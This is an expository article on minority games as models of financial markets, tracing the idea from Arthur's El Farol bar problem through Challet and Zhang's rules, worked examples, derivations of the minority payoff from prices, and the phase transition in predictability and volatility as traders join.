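# Minority games as models of financial markets

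## The minority game and the market it stands for

A minority game is a repeated game in which many players each choose one of two sides, and the players on the less crowded side win. Physicists and economists have used it since the late 1990s as a model of financial markets, with buying and selling as the two sides. The game isolates a difficulty that traders face and weather forecasters do not, which is that a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Traders who believe a forecast that a share will rise buy it, and their buying raises the price. If enough of them buy today, the price rises early, and someone who acts on the same forecast tomorrow pays more and may have nothing left to gain. This two-way influence between what traders believe about a market and what the market does is called reflexivity, a term that the investor George Soros brought into finance.

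### The El Farol bar problem

The game grew out of a problem about El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that had Irish music on Thursday nights in the late 1980s and was unpleasant when crowded. The economist W. Brian Arthur wondered each week whether it was worth going, knowing that other people were wondering too. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) reduced this to 100 people who each decide every week whether to go. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. They don't communicate, and their only information is the attendance in past weeks.

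Suppose all 100 people use the same forecasting method. If it predicts that fewer than 60 will go, everyone goes, and if it predicts that more than 60 will go, everyone stays home. The method is wrong in both cases, and refining it does not help, because any version that everyone adopts fails in the same way. In *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur compares this to the Liar's Paradox, the sentence that is false if it is true.

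So people have to differ in their forecasts, and Arthur used a computer simulation to see what happens when they do. Each of 100 simulated people received a random handful of simple forecasting rules. After attendances of 76, 40, 56, 22 and 35, for example, the rule "same as last week" predicts 35, "same as two weeks ago" predicts 22, and "last week's figure mirrored around 50" predicts 65. Each person followed whichever of their own rules had been the most accurate so far. Average attendance always settled at 60, although weekly attendance kept fluctuating. About 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 and about 60% predicted fewer, while individual rules kept moving in and out of use. Arthur's explanation is that departures from this split correct themselves. If 70% of the rules in use predicted a crowd for some time, only about 30 people would come, so the rules that predict low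 numbers would become the accurate ones and more people would use them again. This needs some variety among the rules, because if every available rule predicted fewer than 60, all 100 people would come every week.

When Arthur presented the paper, the discussant objected that standard game theory already has a solution, since the bar-goers can toss coins. Arthur (2004) recalls the exchange in *Foreword to The Minority Game* and replies that the objection misses the point, which was how people reason when no deductive solution exists. But the objection does narrow what the bar problem proves, which is that a shared forecast cannot stay right if everybody acts on it in the same way. If each person instead goes independently with a probability of about 0.6, attendance averages 60 with a standard deviation of about 5, and a shared forecast of "usually between 50 and 70" stays right for as long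 as people keep tossing coins.

### The rules of the game

In 1997 Challet and Zhang, two physicists at the University of Fribourg, simplified the problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. They moved the threshold from 60% to one half, so that neither side has a built-in advantage, and replaced the attendance figures with a record of only which side had won. With buying and selling as the two sides, the rules are as follows.

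1. An odd number N of players take part, so that one side is always smaller.
2. All players see the same information pattern, μ, which consists of the winning sides of the last m rounds. There are P = 2^m possible patterns.
3. A strategy is a fixed table that prescribes buy (+1) or sell (−1) for every pattern. There are 2^P such tables: 16 for m = 2, 256 for m = 3 and more than four billion for m = 5.
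4. Before play begins, each player draws S strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game.
5. In each round, players look up the current pattern in their highest-scoring strategy and do what it prescribes. A coin toss breaks ties.
6. Excess demand, A(t), is the number of buyers minus the number of sellers in round t. If it is positive, the sellers win, and if it is negative, the buyers win.
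7. Every strategy that prescribed the winning side gains a point and every other strategy loses one, whether or not its owner used it. The new winning side enters the record and the oldest one drops out.

Challet and Zhang gave a point for a correct choice and nothing for a wrong one. The scoring above follows Yeung and Zhang's review *Minority Games* (2008), which also deducts points for wrong choices. A player's strategies rank the same under both schemes. Other versions make the points proportional to the size of A(t), and Moro reports in *The Minority Game* that most properties of the game do not depend on this difference in scoring.

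### Two rounds by hand

A game with five players, two strategies per player and a memory of two rounds (N = 5, S = 2, m = 2) is enough to show the mechanism. In the table below, "sell, buy" means that selling won two rounds ago and buying won the last round. Player 1 has strategies 1a and 1b, player 2 has 2a and 2b, and so on. All scores start at zero.

| Strategy | After sell, sell | After sell, buy | After buy, sell | After buy, buy | Score after round 1 | Score after round 2 |
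|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1b | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 2a | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |
| 2b | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 3a | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 3b | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 4a | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 4b | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 5a | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| 5b | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −2 |

In round 1 there is no record yet, so the game starts from an invented pattern, here "sell, buy", and each player picks a strategy at random. Suppose the picks are 1a, 2b, 3a, 4a and 5a. Players 1, 3 and 4 buy while players 2 and 5 sell, so A(1) = 3 − 2 = +1 and the sellers win. The scores of the four strategies that prescribed selling after "sell, buy" rise to +1, and the scores of the other six fall to −1.

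In round 2, the pattern is "buy, sell". Players 1 and 3 switch to strategies 1b and 3b, which lead by two points. Player 2 stays with 2b and player 5 with 5a. Player 4's strategies are tied, but both prescribe buying, so the coin toss makes no difference. The other four players sell, so A(2) = 1 − 4 = −3, and player 4 wins as the only buyer.

Round 3 would open with the same pattern as round 1, "sell, buy". Selling won in round 1, but it cannot win in round 3, because the leading strategies of players 2, 3 and 5 all prescribe selling after this pattern, and three sellers out of five are a majority. By adapting to the result of round 1, the players have removed the regularity they adapted to.

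The scores also rest on an error. After round 1, strategy 1b had a point for prescribing "sell". But if player 1 had sold, there would have been three sellers and two buyers, and selling would have lost. The economist Willemien Kets (2007) points out in *The minority game* that players credit an unused strategy with a win that using it would have prevented. They ignore their market impact, the change in the price that a trader's own order causes. The split of three against two in round 1 was already a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by changing sides alone, but the players left it immediately. Every split with the smallest possible majority is a Nash equilibrium, and five players have 20 such splits. It is also an equilibrium for every player to toss a fair coin in each round, but a player who detects a pattern in the others' choices can do better than the coin, which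 gives players a reason to study the record.

Kets defends random tables as a description of traders by arguing that no strategy in this game is reasonable by itself. Most of the tables have no sensible interpretation, but any table works if the other players' tables lead them to choose the opposite side.

The players' payoffs sum to −1 in round 1 (two winners, three losers) and −3 in round 2. Losers always outnumber winners, so the group as a whole loses in every round, and it loses more when the split is more lopsided.

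Challet and Zhang simulated the game with 1,001 players. The number on each side fluctuated around half the players, and the fluctuations shrank as the players' memory grew from 6 to 8 to 10 rounds, even though every player was selfish. In a population that mixed memories of 1 to 10 rounds, players with longer memories scored higher on average, but memory beyond about 6 rounds added little. Having more strategies made players do worse, because they switched more often and tended to switch to a strategy just before it failed. Over long runs the average scores of all the strategies converged, so persistent losers had no worse strategies than anyone else. They had used them at the wrong moments or had drawn an unlucky combination. Challet and Zhang compared the game to arbitrage in finance, because active players who notice an obvious advantage on one side crowd into it until the advantage is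 gone.

### Efficient markets and stylised facts

Economists call a market informationally efficient, with respect to a given body of public information, if nobody can use that information to predict returns. The standard formulation comes from Fama's *Efficient Capital Markets* (1970), which defines an efficient market as one whose prices "fully reflect" available information. Given some account of what a normal return is, it follows that no trading system based on that information can expect to beat it. Competition among traders produces this efficiency. Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, efficient markets, and the Nobel Prize* explains that traders who see a sign of higher future value buy, and keep bidding the price up until it fully reflects the sign.

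Fama sorted tests of market efficiency by the information they involve: past prices (the weak form), public announcements such as company earnings (the semi-strong form) and private knowledge (the strong form). The basic minority game is relevant to the weak form because its players see only past outcomes.

Information and trading cost money, so Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, calls the extreme version of the efficient market hypothesis "surely false". In the more sensible version, prices reflect information up to the point where acting on any more of it would cost more than it earns. Fama considers it a more serious problem that nobody can test efficiency by itself. Every test also assumes a model of normal returns, so a predictable return may mean that the market is inefficient or that the model is wrong. The minority game avoids this ambiguity because its two sides are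 symmetrical and it has no reward for bearing risk. If buyers outnumber sellers on average after some pattern, that pattern carries usable information. The quantity H, or predictability, measures how much usable information there is.

"Efficiency" has a second meaning in this literature. Farmer, Shubik and Smith, in *Economics*, distinguish informational efficiency from allocative efficiency, which concerns how well the participants fare as a group. In the game, allocative efficiency means having as many winners as the rules allow. Round 2 above was inefficient in this sense because it had one winner where there could have been two, whether or not anyone could have predicted the result.

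Real returns are hard to predict in direction, yet they have a good deal of structure. Stylised facts are statistical regularities that recur in many different markets, and Farmer (1999), in *Physicists Attempt to Scale the Ivory Towers of Finance*, reviews the main ones:

- Returns have almost no correlation with earlier returns at intervals longer than about 15 to 30 minutes.
- The distribution of returns has fat tails, so extreme moves are much more common than under the normal, bell-shaped distribution. In five-minute returns of 1,000 large US companies over two years, the share of moves beyond a given size fell roughly with the cube of that size. Doubling the size made such moves about eight times rarer.
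- Volatility clusters. Large moves tend to follow large moves, up or down, and the correlation between the sizes of daily moves lasts for weeks or months.
- Returns over longer periods come closer to the normal distribution, but slowly. For periods shorter than about a month the deviations remain strong.

### What the game leaves out

Challet and Zhang describe their model as "by design without fundamentals". It has no company, dividends or news, so all movement comes from the players' reactions to one another. In *Modeling Market Mechanism with Evolutionary Games*, Zhang explains that the aim was to study a market's internal dynamics without outside influences. Zhang also concedes that the game in its first form lacks a price. It has winners and losers, and a later step has to turn A(t) into a price change.

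The game also leaves out wealth. Challet, Chessa and colleagues, in *From Minority Games to real markets*, point out that all players carry the same weight, that their wealth doesn't change when they win or lose, and that they must play every round however much they lose. A real trader who kept losing, as players 1 and 3 did in both rounds of the example, would eventually go bankrupt or give up.

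The game has no holding periods either. A share buyer's profit or loss depends on the price at which they later sell, which may be minutes or years after the purchase. In the game, each round settles at once, and nobody carries a position into the next.

### Metaphor or market model

How much these omissions matter depends on how one interprets the game, and one reading treats it as a metaphor. Farmer calls the connection to markets "only metaphorical", because the game has no prices or trading, and because traders make money by anticipating the majority, not by belonging to the minority. Moro considers the link conceptual and notes that the same minority rule applies to drivers choosing between roads and to data packets in a network. Nearly two decades after Farmer, *A bright future for financial agent-based models* (2018) still classes the game as a general problem in game theory which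 "formally is not a financial market problem". On this reading, the game is useful if it makes competition among forecasters easier to understand, and price data can neither confirm nor refute it.

The other reading treats the game as a simplified market model that can be tested against data. Challet, Chessa and colleagues start from the basic game because they can solve it mathematically, then add missing market features and look for fat tails and volatility clustering in the resulting prices. They also propose measuring how long a real market's returns take to approach the normal distribution, which should indicate how far that market is from the point at which its predictability vanishes. Ruch, Wakeling and Zhang go further in *The Interactive Minority Game*, presenting even the traditional game as a "simple yet realistic model" of how financial markets work.

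Challet, Marsili and Zhang acknowledge in *Minority Games and stylized facts* that the minority game began as a generic model of competing, adaptive agents, and that most papers about it nevertheless cite financial markets as their motivation. To justify that motivation, modellers have to derive the minority rule from buying and selling at actual prices, and answer Farmer's objection that profit comes from anticipating the majority. When an extended version of the game reproduces the stylised facts, modellers also need to show whether the minority rule or the features they added produced them.

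## How buying and selling becomes a minority rule

The everyday argument for the minority rule is that when most traders want to buy, the price is high, which favors sellers, and when most want to sell, the price is low, which favors buyers. The thesis *Instability and Information* (2015) follows this argument with the question "High or low with respect to what?" Someone who sells a share for €104 has done well if the price then drops to €100 and badly if it climbs to €110. Deriving the rule therefore requires both a formula that turns orders into a price and a benchmark for judging the price a trader got.

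### From orders to a price

De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, start from a market in which all orders go through at a single price. Every buyer spends €1. Every seller offers €1 worth of shares at the previous price p(t−1), which is 1/p(t−1) shares. With N traders and an excess demand of A, there are (N + A)/2 buyers and (N − A)/2 sellers. The market clears, meaning that every order goes through in full, if the new price equals the buyers' money divided by the sellers' shares:

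p(t) = p(t−1) × (N + A) / (N − A)

If N = 1,001 and A = 21, then 511 traders buy and 490 sell. With a previous price of €100, the buyers bring €511 and the sellers bring 4.9 shares, so the new price is 511/4.9 = €104.29. The log return, which is the change in the natural logarithm of the price, is ln(511/490) = 0.04196. When A is small compared with N, the log return is very close to 2A/N, which is also 0.04196 here.

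Models in this literature usually adopt the more general form r(t) = A(t)/λ, where r is the log return and λ is the liquidity, or market depth. The larger λ is, the less a given imbalance moves the price. The clearing formula corresponds to λ = N/2. De Martino and Marsili write λ = N, which drops a factor of 2 but does not affect who wins. Challet and colleagues make a more important change by defining the return as minus A divided by the trading volume, so a surplus of buyers lowers the price. With that sign, a trader who earns the return of the current round is already playing a minority game, but only because the price moves in the wrong direction.

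Leaving λ adjustable makes it possible to limit price swings. If 1,001 traders toss coins, A is typically about 32 in either direction, and the clearing formula then moves the price by about 6% in every round. A larger λ reduces these moves, but the orders no longer match, and somebody has to fill the gap. Andersen and Sornette, in *The $-Game*, point out that the equation r = A/λ implicitly requires a market maker, a dealer who sells when there are too many buyers and buys when there are too many sellers. This dealer can accumulate a large stock of shares. Jefferies and Johnson, in *Designing agent-based market models*, therefore add a second term to the equation, so that the market maker lowers the price when holding too many shares and raises it when short of them.

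### Order imbalances and prices in real markets

In real markets, prices move in the direction of the order imbalance, as the formula assumes. Andersen and Sornette cite a study of New York Stock Exchange shares from 1988 to 1998 in which Chordia, Roll and Subrahmanyam found that excess buy orders went with rising prices and excess sell orders with falling ones. That correlation alone doesn't show that the orders moved the prices, because a price change can also trigger new orders.

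Takahashi (2025), in *Returns and Order Flow Imbalances*, separated the effect of orders on prices from the effect of prices on orders, using second-by-second data on S&P 500 futures from 1,490 trading days between 2008 and 2013. The sizes of price shocks and order shocks vary over time. If the strength of each effect stays fixed while they vary, the method can estimate both effects from the changing correlations between prices and orders. Each affected the other, and almost all of the adjustment was over within a second. The effect of orders on prices was broadly in line with a simple model in which it equals one divided by twice the depth, the number of contracts waiting at the best prices. Depth thus plays the role of λ. Takahashi's measure of imbalance is broader than A because it also counts new and cancelled limit orders (offers to trade at a stated price).

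The straight-line relation holds only for small imbalances. Patzelt and Bouchaud (2017), in *Universal scaling and nonlinearity of aggregate price impact in financial markets*, examined heavily traded shares and futures on three trading platforms. The average return grew in proportion to the imbalance in traded volume, then flattened out. When they measured the imbalance by number of orders, which is closer to A than volume is, the return peaked at an imbalance of about 50% and fell back towards zero at larger imbalances. The most one-sided order flow occurred while the price was stuck at one level. By contrast, the clearing formula triples the price when A is half of N and sends it to infinity as A approaches N.

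λ also varies with the time scale. Patzelt and Bouchaud found that the initial slope shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the fourth root of the number of trades grouped together, so the same imbalance moves the price half as much when it builds up over sixteen times as many trades. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) confirms this exponent for EUROSTOXX futures. Only the sign of the effect and its rough proportionality when A is small are usable in the minority game.

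### The zero-sum argument

Challet and colleagues justify the minority rule without using a price formula. They argue that markets reallocate resources, so trading by itself creates no gain: "If some agent gains, some other must lose." De Martino and Marsili describe a similar argument, which they call naïve. In it, transaction costs turn the zero-sum game into a losing one on average.

This argument shows that traders as a group cannot profit from trading with one another, but not that most of them lose. If nine traders gain €10 each and a tenth loses €90, the total is zero, and a fee of €1 per trader still leaves nine winners and one loser. The argument also doesn't show that losing depends on which side a trader chose. The minority rule requires the traders on the more crowded side to lose each round, and to establish that, we need to know what their purchases and sales are worth.

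### Marsili's derivation

Marsili (2001), in *Market mechanism and expectations in minority and majority games*, obtained the rule from the traders' expectations. De Martino and Marsili set out the steps:

1. A trader who spends €1 at price p(t) gets 1/p(t) shares. At the next price they are worth p(t+1)/p(t), so the profit is p(t+1)/p(t) − 1.
2. Nobody knows p(t+1) yet, so the trader substitutes an expectation, (1 − ψ)p(t) + ψp(t−1). The number ψ describes the trader's belief. The expected price change is −ψ times the last price change.
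3. The buyer's expected profit is therefore −ψ[p(t) − p(t−1)]/p(t). With the clearing formula for p(t), this becomes −2ψA/(N + A).
4. A seller gives up 1/p(t−1) shares at price p(t) and gains if the price falls afterwards. The same substitution gives an expected profit of +2ψA/(N − A).
5. If A is small compared with N, both results are close to −(2ψ/N)aA, where a is +1 for a buyer and −1 for a seller.

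If ψ is positive, the payoff is a positive number times −aA, so traders whose orders have the opposite sign to the excess demand receive a positive payoff, as in the minority game. If ψ is negative, the larger side wins, and the game is a majority game. The table shows both cases for the earlier example, in which 511 buyers and 490 sellers moved the price from €100 to €104.29.

| ψ | Expected next price | Buyer's expected profit per €1 | Seller's expected profit per €1 |
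|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | €102.14 | −2.05 cents | +2.14 cents |
| 0 | €104.29 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | €106.43 | +2.05 cents | −2.14 cents |

A trader with ψ = 0.5 expects half of the rise to reverse. To this trader €104.29 is a high price, so selling was right and buying was a mistake. De Martino and Marsili call such traders fundamentalists, because they believe that the price fluctuates around a fixed value, or contrarians, because they bet against the last move. A trader with ψ = −0.5 is a trend follower, who expects a further rise half as large as the last one and so regards €104.29 as cheap.

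In the example with ψ = 0.5, the 511 buyers, who are the majority, together expect to lose €10.50, and the 490 sellers together expect to gain the same amount, so the expected payoffs sum to zero. The simplified payoff −aA is not zero-sum, because step 5 replaces both N + A and N − A by N. Each of the 511 buyers then loses 21 points and each of the 490 sellers gains 21, for a total of −441. The collective loss in the basic game therefore comes from the approximation. One can reinterpret it as a trading cost, but it does not follow from how the market clears.

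### A payoff that rests on a belief

Marsili's derivation produces a minority rule only if traders hold contrarian beliefs, and it sets the payoff before those beliefs can be checked. Suppose a contrarian buys at €104.29 and the price then rises to €110. The trader has made money, but the strategy that recommended buying has lost points, because its score depends on the price the trader expected, not the actual price.

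Traders' beliefs can be consistent with the market they create. In *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models*, Ferreira and Marsili state that this requires excess demand in the next round to equal, on average, −ψ times its present value. If ψ = 0.5, an excess demand of 21 must be followed by one of −10.5 on average. Marsili found that expectations are self-fulfilling in the minority game, where price moves tend to reverse. They are also self-fulfilling in the majority game, so consistency does not favour either rule.

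In real markets, returns have almost no correlation with earlier returns beyond about half an hour. A belief that matches this average would have ψ close to zero, and the payoff would vanish. A contrarian could reply that reversals may still follow particular patterns. *Price return auto-correlation and predictability in agent-based models of financial markets*, by Challet and Galla, uses simulated games to show that returns can have almost no correlation overall but a strong one between successive occurrences of the same pattern. The contrarian's reply is logically sound, but it relies on a claim that would have to be tested for each pattern rather than on a general fact about markets.

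### A purchase and a later sale

A trader makes a real profit only through a round trip, which means buying and later selling, or selling and later buying back. Jefferies and Johnson give the example of traders who keep buying while the majority sells. These traders win every round of the minority game because they buy below the previous price each time, but they end up with a large stock of nearly worthless shares.

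In a worked example, Jefferies and Johnson give a trader $100 and set the price at $10. If the trader orders a share while most others are selling, the order goes through at $9, and selling the share at $10 in the next round leaves the trader with $101. If most others are buying, the trader pays $11, sells at $10 and has $99 left. The minority trade wins only because the price returns to $10 in both cases. If the price had fallen from $9 to $8, the minority trade would have lost a dollar, and if it had risen from $11 to $12, the majority trade would have gained a dollar.

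Whether the market is a minority game also depends on the price at which orders go through. Li and Savit's *Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model* compares two possibilities. If buyers pay the old price and then value their shares at the new one, they gain at once whenever buyers are in the majority, so the market is a majority game. If they pay the new price, as in the clearing formula, the trade itself brings neither gain nor loss, and only later price changes matter. Traders get an immediate minority payoff only if they pay the new price and value the shares closer to the old one, as happens when ψ is positive.

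Challet and Galla calculate the profit of a complete round trip. Let p now stand for the logarithm of the price, with λ = 1. A trader takes a position a at time t (+1 for buying) and closes it with the opposite order at a later time t′. The profit has three parts:

profit = −aA(t) + a[p(t′) − p(t)] − (−a)A(t′)

The first and last parts are minority payoffs for the opening and closing orders. The middle part is the gain from holding the position, and it rewards the trader for choosing the side that the majority takes later. Suppose a trader buys when A = 21, holds while A is 10 and then 15, and sells when A = −8. Both orders are on the majority side, so they incur penalties of 21 and 8 points. The price rises by 46 points between the decision to buy and the decision to sell, so the profit is 46 − 21 − 8 = 17 points. Of those 46 points, 21 come from the opening round and cancel the first penalty.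 That penalty measures how far the price moved between the decision to buy and the purchase, and the profit after the purchase depends only on later rounds.

This answers part of Farmer's objection that traders profit from anticipating the majority. They do so while they hold a position, but they want to be in the minority when they get out. *Inter-pattern speculation* (Challet, 2005) concludes that the minority parts of a trade count less the longer a trader holds the position. Andersen and Sornette's $-game rewards strategies only according to the price change after the trade.

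### Where the minority rule survives

If every trader reverses every trade one round later, the minority rule follows without any assumption about traders' beliefs. Ferreira and Marsili show that the profit of such a round trip is proportional to aA(t+1), the trader's first order times the next round's excess demand. When all traders open and close together, the second round's orders reverse the first's, so A(t+1) = −A(t) and the profit is proportional to −aA(t), exactly as in the minority game. They also simulated two equal groups that open positions in alternate rounds. Volatility still behaved much as in the minority game, but with few patterns per trader the outcomes remained predictable, unlike those of the minority game.

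Li and Savit found another way for trading to follow a minority rule. Their simulated traders earn points when the majority takes the same side one round later, so the scoring itself doesn't favour the minority. Each trader also has a fixed opinion of what the asset is worth, and refuses to buy above that value or sell below it. When the price rises, some buyers drop out and some sellers come in, which tends to push the price back down. The strategies that recommended selling during the rise, when sellers were in the minority, then earn the points. Under the most favourable settings, this happened in about 78% of rounds. The effect depends on how many traders change their minds after a given price move. If too few do, the next price move is about as likely to continue the last one as to reverse it. If too many do, the price swings from one extreme to the other.

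Challet and colleagues defend the rule more broadly, as a "coarse grained" description that treats both the traders' reasoning and the trading mechanism as black boxes. They expect microscopic details to matter little if statistical laws govern the market as a whole. This is a fair reason to ignore order sizes or the exact form of the price equation, but not the sign of ψ, because changing the sign turns the same market into the opposite game. *Statistical mechanics of the mixed majority-minority game with random external information* describes the minority mechanism as "a strong assumption on the behavioral traits and expectations of players". De Martino and Marsili themselves call the game "a rather crude approximation", since the payoff of a single transaction means little without the one that closes it.

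The approximation is best for people who bet on reversals and trade in and out quickly. Challet's example is the market maker, who tries to keep the price stable to limit the risk of holding shares, so their trading tends to reverse price moves. The approximation is worst for an investor who buys a share and keeps it for ten years, because almost all of their profit or loss comes from the part of the round trip that the minority game leaves out.

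## Predictability and volatility as more traders join

In the minority game, which takes the minority rule as an approximation, competition over the same public information removes predictable price moves once there are about three traders for every information pattern. It does not keep buyers and sellers in balance, however, and if traders react quickly to past results, the imbalance gets worse as more traders join.

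### Measuring volatility and predictability

Volatility, σ², is the average of A² over all rounds. To find the predictability, H, sort the rounds by the pattern that preceded them and take the mean excess demand after each pattern μ, written ⟨A|μ⟩. Then square these means and average them over the P patterns:

H = (1/P) Σ ⟨A|μ⟩²

Squaring prevents a surplus of buyers after one pattern from cancelling a surplus of sellers after another. The table shows three invented markets with five traders and two patterns. Each pattern occurs four times.

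| Market | A after pattern 1 | A after pattern 2 | σ² | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | +1, +1, +1, +1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mixed | +3, −1, +3, −1 | +1, −1, +1, −1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Swinging | +5, −5, +5, −5 | +5, −5, +5, −5 | 25 | 0 |

In the mixed market, A averages 1 after pattern 1 and 0 after pattern 2, so H = (1² + 0²)/2 = 0.5. A² averages 5 after pattern 1 and 1 after pattern 2, so σ² = (5 + 1)/2 = 3. With five traders tossing coins, σ² would be 5 and H would be 0.

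With the payoff −aA, the payoffs in a round add up to −A². Volatility is therefore also the group's average loss per round, as Marsili, Challet and Zecchina point out in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*. The steady market has the smallest loss that five traders can achieve, although anyone who knows the pattern can predict every outcome. The swinging market has the largest possible loss, and knowing the pattern doesn't help predict which side will win.

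A positive H does not guarantee a profit either. For example, a newcomer to the steady market who sells after pattern 1 turns an excess demand of +1 into 0 and earns nothing. Marsili and colleagues calculate that, in general, a newcomer with the best possible strategy earns the average size of the predictable imbalance minus one point for their own market impact.

### One curve for all market sizes

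Savit, Manuca and Riolo made the first systematic measurements in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*. They simulated games with 11 to 1,001 players and two strategies each, usually for 10,000 rounds. For 101 players, they ran 32 games at each memory length, with new random tables for each game. When players had very short memories, volatility was far above the coin-tossing level and differed widely from game to game. It was lowest, well below the coin-tossing level, at a memory of six rounds. With longer memories, it slowly rose back to that level.

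Larger groups reached their minimum volatility at longer memories. But when Savit and colleagues plotted σ²/N against 2^m/N, the results for all group sizes and memory lengths fell on nearly the same curve. So volatility per trader depends on the number of patterns per trader, α = P/N, rather than on P or N separately.

Volatility appeared to be lowest near α = 0.5. This estimate was imprecise because each extra round of memory doubles the number of patterns, so with 101 players, α jumps from 0.32 at m = 5 to 0.63 at m = 6. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues tested values in between by merging some pairs of patterns that differed only in their oldest round, which allowed any number of patterns between two powers of 2. They found the minimum at about α = 0.35.

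Savit and colleagues also counted how often each side won after each pattern. In games with 101 players and m = 4, both sides won equally often after each of the 16 patterns, and no player won more than half of the rounds in the long run. At m = 6, buyers won more often after some patterns and sellers after others, and some players won significantly more than half the time. At m = 5, both sides still won equally often, but volatility was already below the coin-tossing level, so a market can be unpredictable and fairly well coordinated at once.

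In *Phase Transition and Symmetry Breaking in the Minority Game*, Challet and Marsili identified the change as a phase transition, an abrupt change in collective behavior such as freezing. Buying and selling are equally good after every pattern in the unpredictable phase, but this symmetry is broken in the predictable phase.

### Many patterns per trader

With 101 traders and a memory of 11 rounds, there are 2,048 patterns, or about 20 per trader. A trader's two random tables give the same order after about half of them, leaving the trader no choice. So after any given pattern, about 50 traders have fixed orders. These rarely balance, and the surplus, typically √(N/2) or about 7, is always on the same side for that pattern. The other traders choose between their tables almost at random, which adds an unpredictable imbalance of about the same size.

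The fixed and random parts each contribute N/2 to σ², so volatility is N, as with coin tossing. But the fixed part is the same each time a pattern recurs, so H is about N/2. Manuca and colleagues confirmed that for m = 11 the observed winning frequencies were nearly identical to those calculated from the tables alone, assuming traders chose between their tables at random. Two occurrences of the same pattern had the same winning side about two-thirds of the time, compared with half for coin tossing.

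Traders who look for profit cannot remove these regularities, because switching tables changes a trader's orders after about half of all patterns. A switch that reduces a surplus after one pattern may increase one after another pattern. In this example, 101 choices between two tables are far too few to cancel 2,048 imbalances. If more traders join while the number of patterns stays the same, the number of choices increases, and both H and σ²/N fall.

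### How profit-seeking lowers H

In the steady market, for example, three traders buy and two sell after pattern 1. Suppose one of the buyers has a second table that differs from the first only in selling after pattern 1. The second table gains points as long as A is +1, so the trader eventually switches to it. Then there are two buyers and three sellers, A is −1, and the first table gains points. In the long run the trader uses each table half the time. The mean of A after pattern 1 drops from 1 to 0, so H falls from 1 to 0.5. Volatility remains at 1 and the trader is still in the majority every time, but the outcome after pattern 1 is no longer predictable.

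Challet, Marsili and Zecchina proved in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents* that this happens in general. They made the score changes proportional to A, drew the information patterns at random, and let traders favor the higher-scoring table without always using it. With two tables per trader, the argument has four steps.

1. Let mᵢ describe how trader i divides their time between the tables: +1 means always the first, −1 always the second, and 0 half and half.
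2. The mean excess demand after pattern μ is ⟨A|μ⟩ = Ω(μ) + Σ ξᵢ(μ)mᵢ. Here Ω(μ) is the sum of the orders on which the traders' tables agree. The number ξᵢ(μ) is 0 if trader i's tables agree after μ. If they disagree, it is +1 when the first table buys and −1 when it sells.
3. A table's score depends on its results after all P patterns, so it changes systematically only over periods of about P rounds. Over such a period, the first table gains on the second at an average rate of −2ξᵢ(μ)⟨A|μ⟩ per round, averaged over the patterns.
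4. This rate is exactly the negative of the slope of H with respect to mᵢ. The table that is gaining points is therefore always the one whose heavier use would lower H.

Each trader follows the table with the better score, and together they push the predictability H down to its minimum, although none of them is trying to make the market unpredictable. Challet and colleagues calculated this minimum for a typical draw of tables using the replica method, which physicists developed for disordered magnets. For very large N, the minimum is positive when α is above 0.3374 and zero when α is below it.

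The proof depends on averaging out short-term fluctuations in the scores. Galla, Mosetti and Zhang therefore caution, in *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets*, that the actual game does not lower H at every step. Volatility in the unpredictable phase depends on these fluctuations, and at the time of their review nobody had a full analytical solution for that phase.

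### Frozen traders and the critical point

At the minimum of H, traders divide into two groups. For some, one table keeps outperforming the other, so the gap between their scores grows without limit and these traders never switch again. Physicists call them frozen. For the rest, the two tables perform equally well on average, the gap stays small, and the traders keep switching.

Each switching trader gives the market one adjustable quantity, which is how often that trader uses each table. For H to be zero, the mean of A must be zero after every pattern, which imposes P conditions. H can therefore reach zero only if there are at least as many switching traders as patterns, and De Martino and Marsili show that the transition occurs where the two numbers are equal. At α = 0.3374, about 34% of traders switch and 66% are frozen. At α = 1, the formula of Challet and colleagues gives about 43% frozen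 traders, and the 57% who switch are fewer than the patterns.

The same formulas give σ² of about 0.11N at the critical point. With 1,001 traders, the typical imbalance is about 11, compared with 32 if they chose by tossing coins. Volatility is so low because most of the predictable imbalance has gone and the many frozen traders add no random switching.

A market can also reach the critical point if each trader has more strategies. According to Marsili and colleagues, the critical value of α is about S/2 − 0.66 for S strategies per trader, which gives 0.84 for three strategies and 1.34 for four. A market with 1,024 patterns becomes unpredictable with about 3,000 traders if each has two strategies, but with fewer than 800 if each has four. As long as H is positive, an individual trader benefits from having more strategies. But if everyone adds strategies, the market enters the unpredictable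 phase and volatility starts to rise. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which people pursuing their own benefit overuse a shared resource.

### Crowds below the critical point

Below α = 0.3374, H remains zero, but volatility can rise far above the coin-tossing level. Savit and colleagues explain this by following a single pattern in a market with very many traders. When the pattern first occurs, traders have no reason to prefer either of their tables, and their orders split almost evenly. Suppose the sellers narrowly win. Every table that prescribes selling after this pattern gains a point, and at the next occurrence traders use such a table if they have one. Only a quarter have no such table, so about three-quarters sell. The buyers win by a wide margin, the scores even out, and the third occurrence resembles the first.

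With 1,001 traders, A would be about 32 in either direction on odd occurrences and about 500 on even ones. σ² would then be roughly 126,000, or N²/8, compared with 1,001 if the traders tossed coins. The average trader would win only about 37% of rounds.

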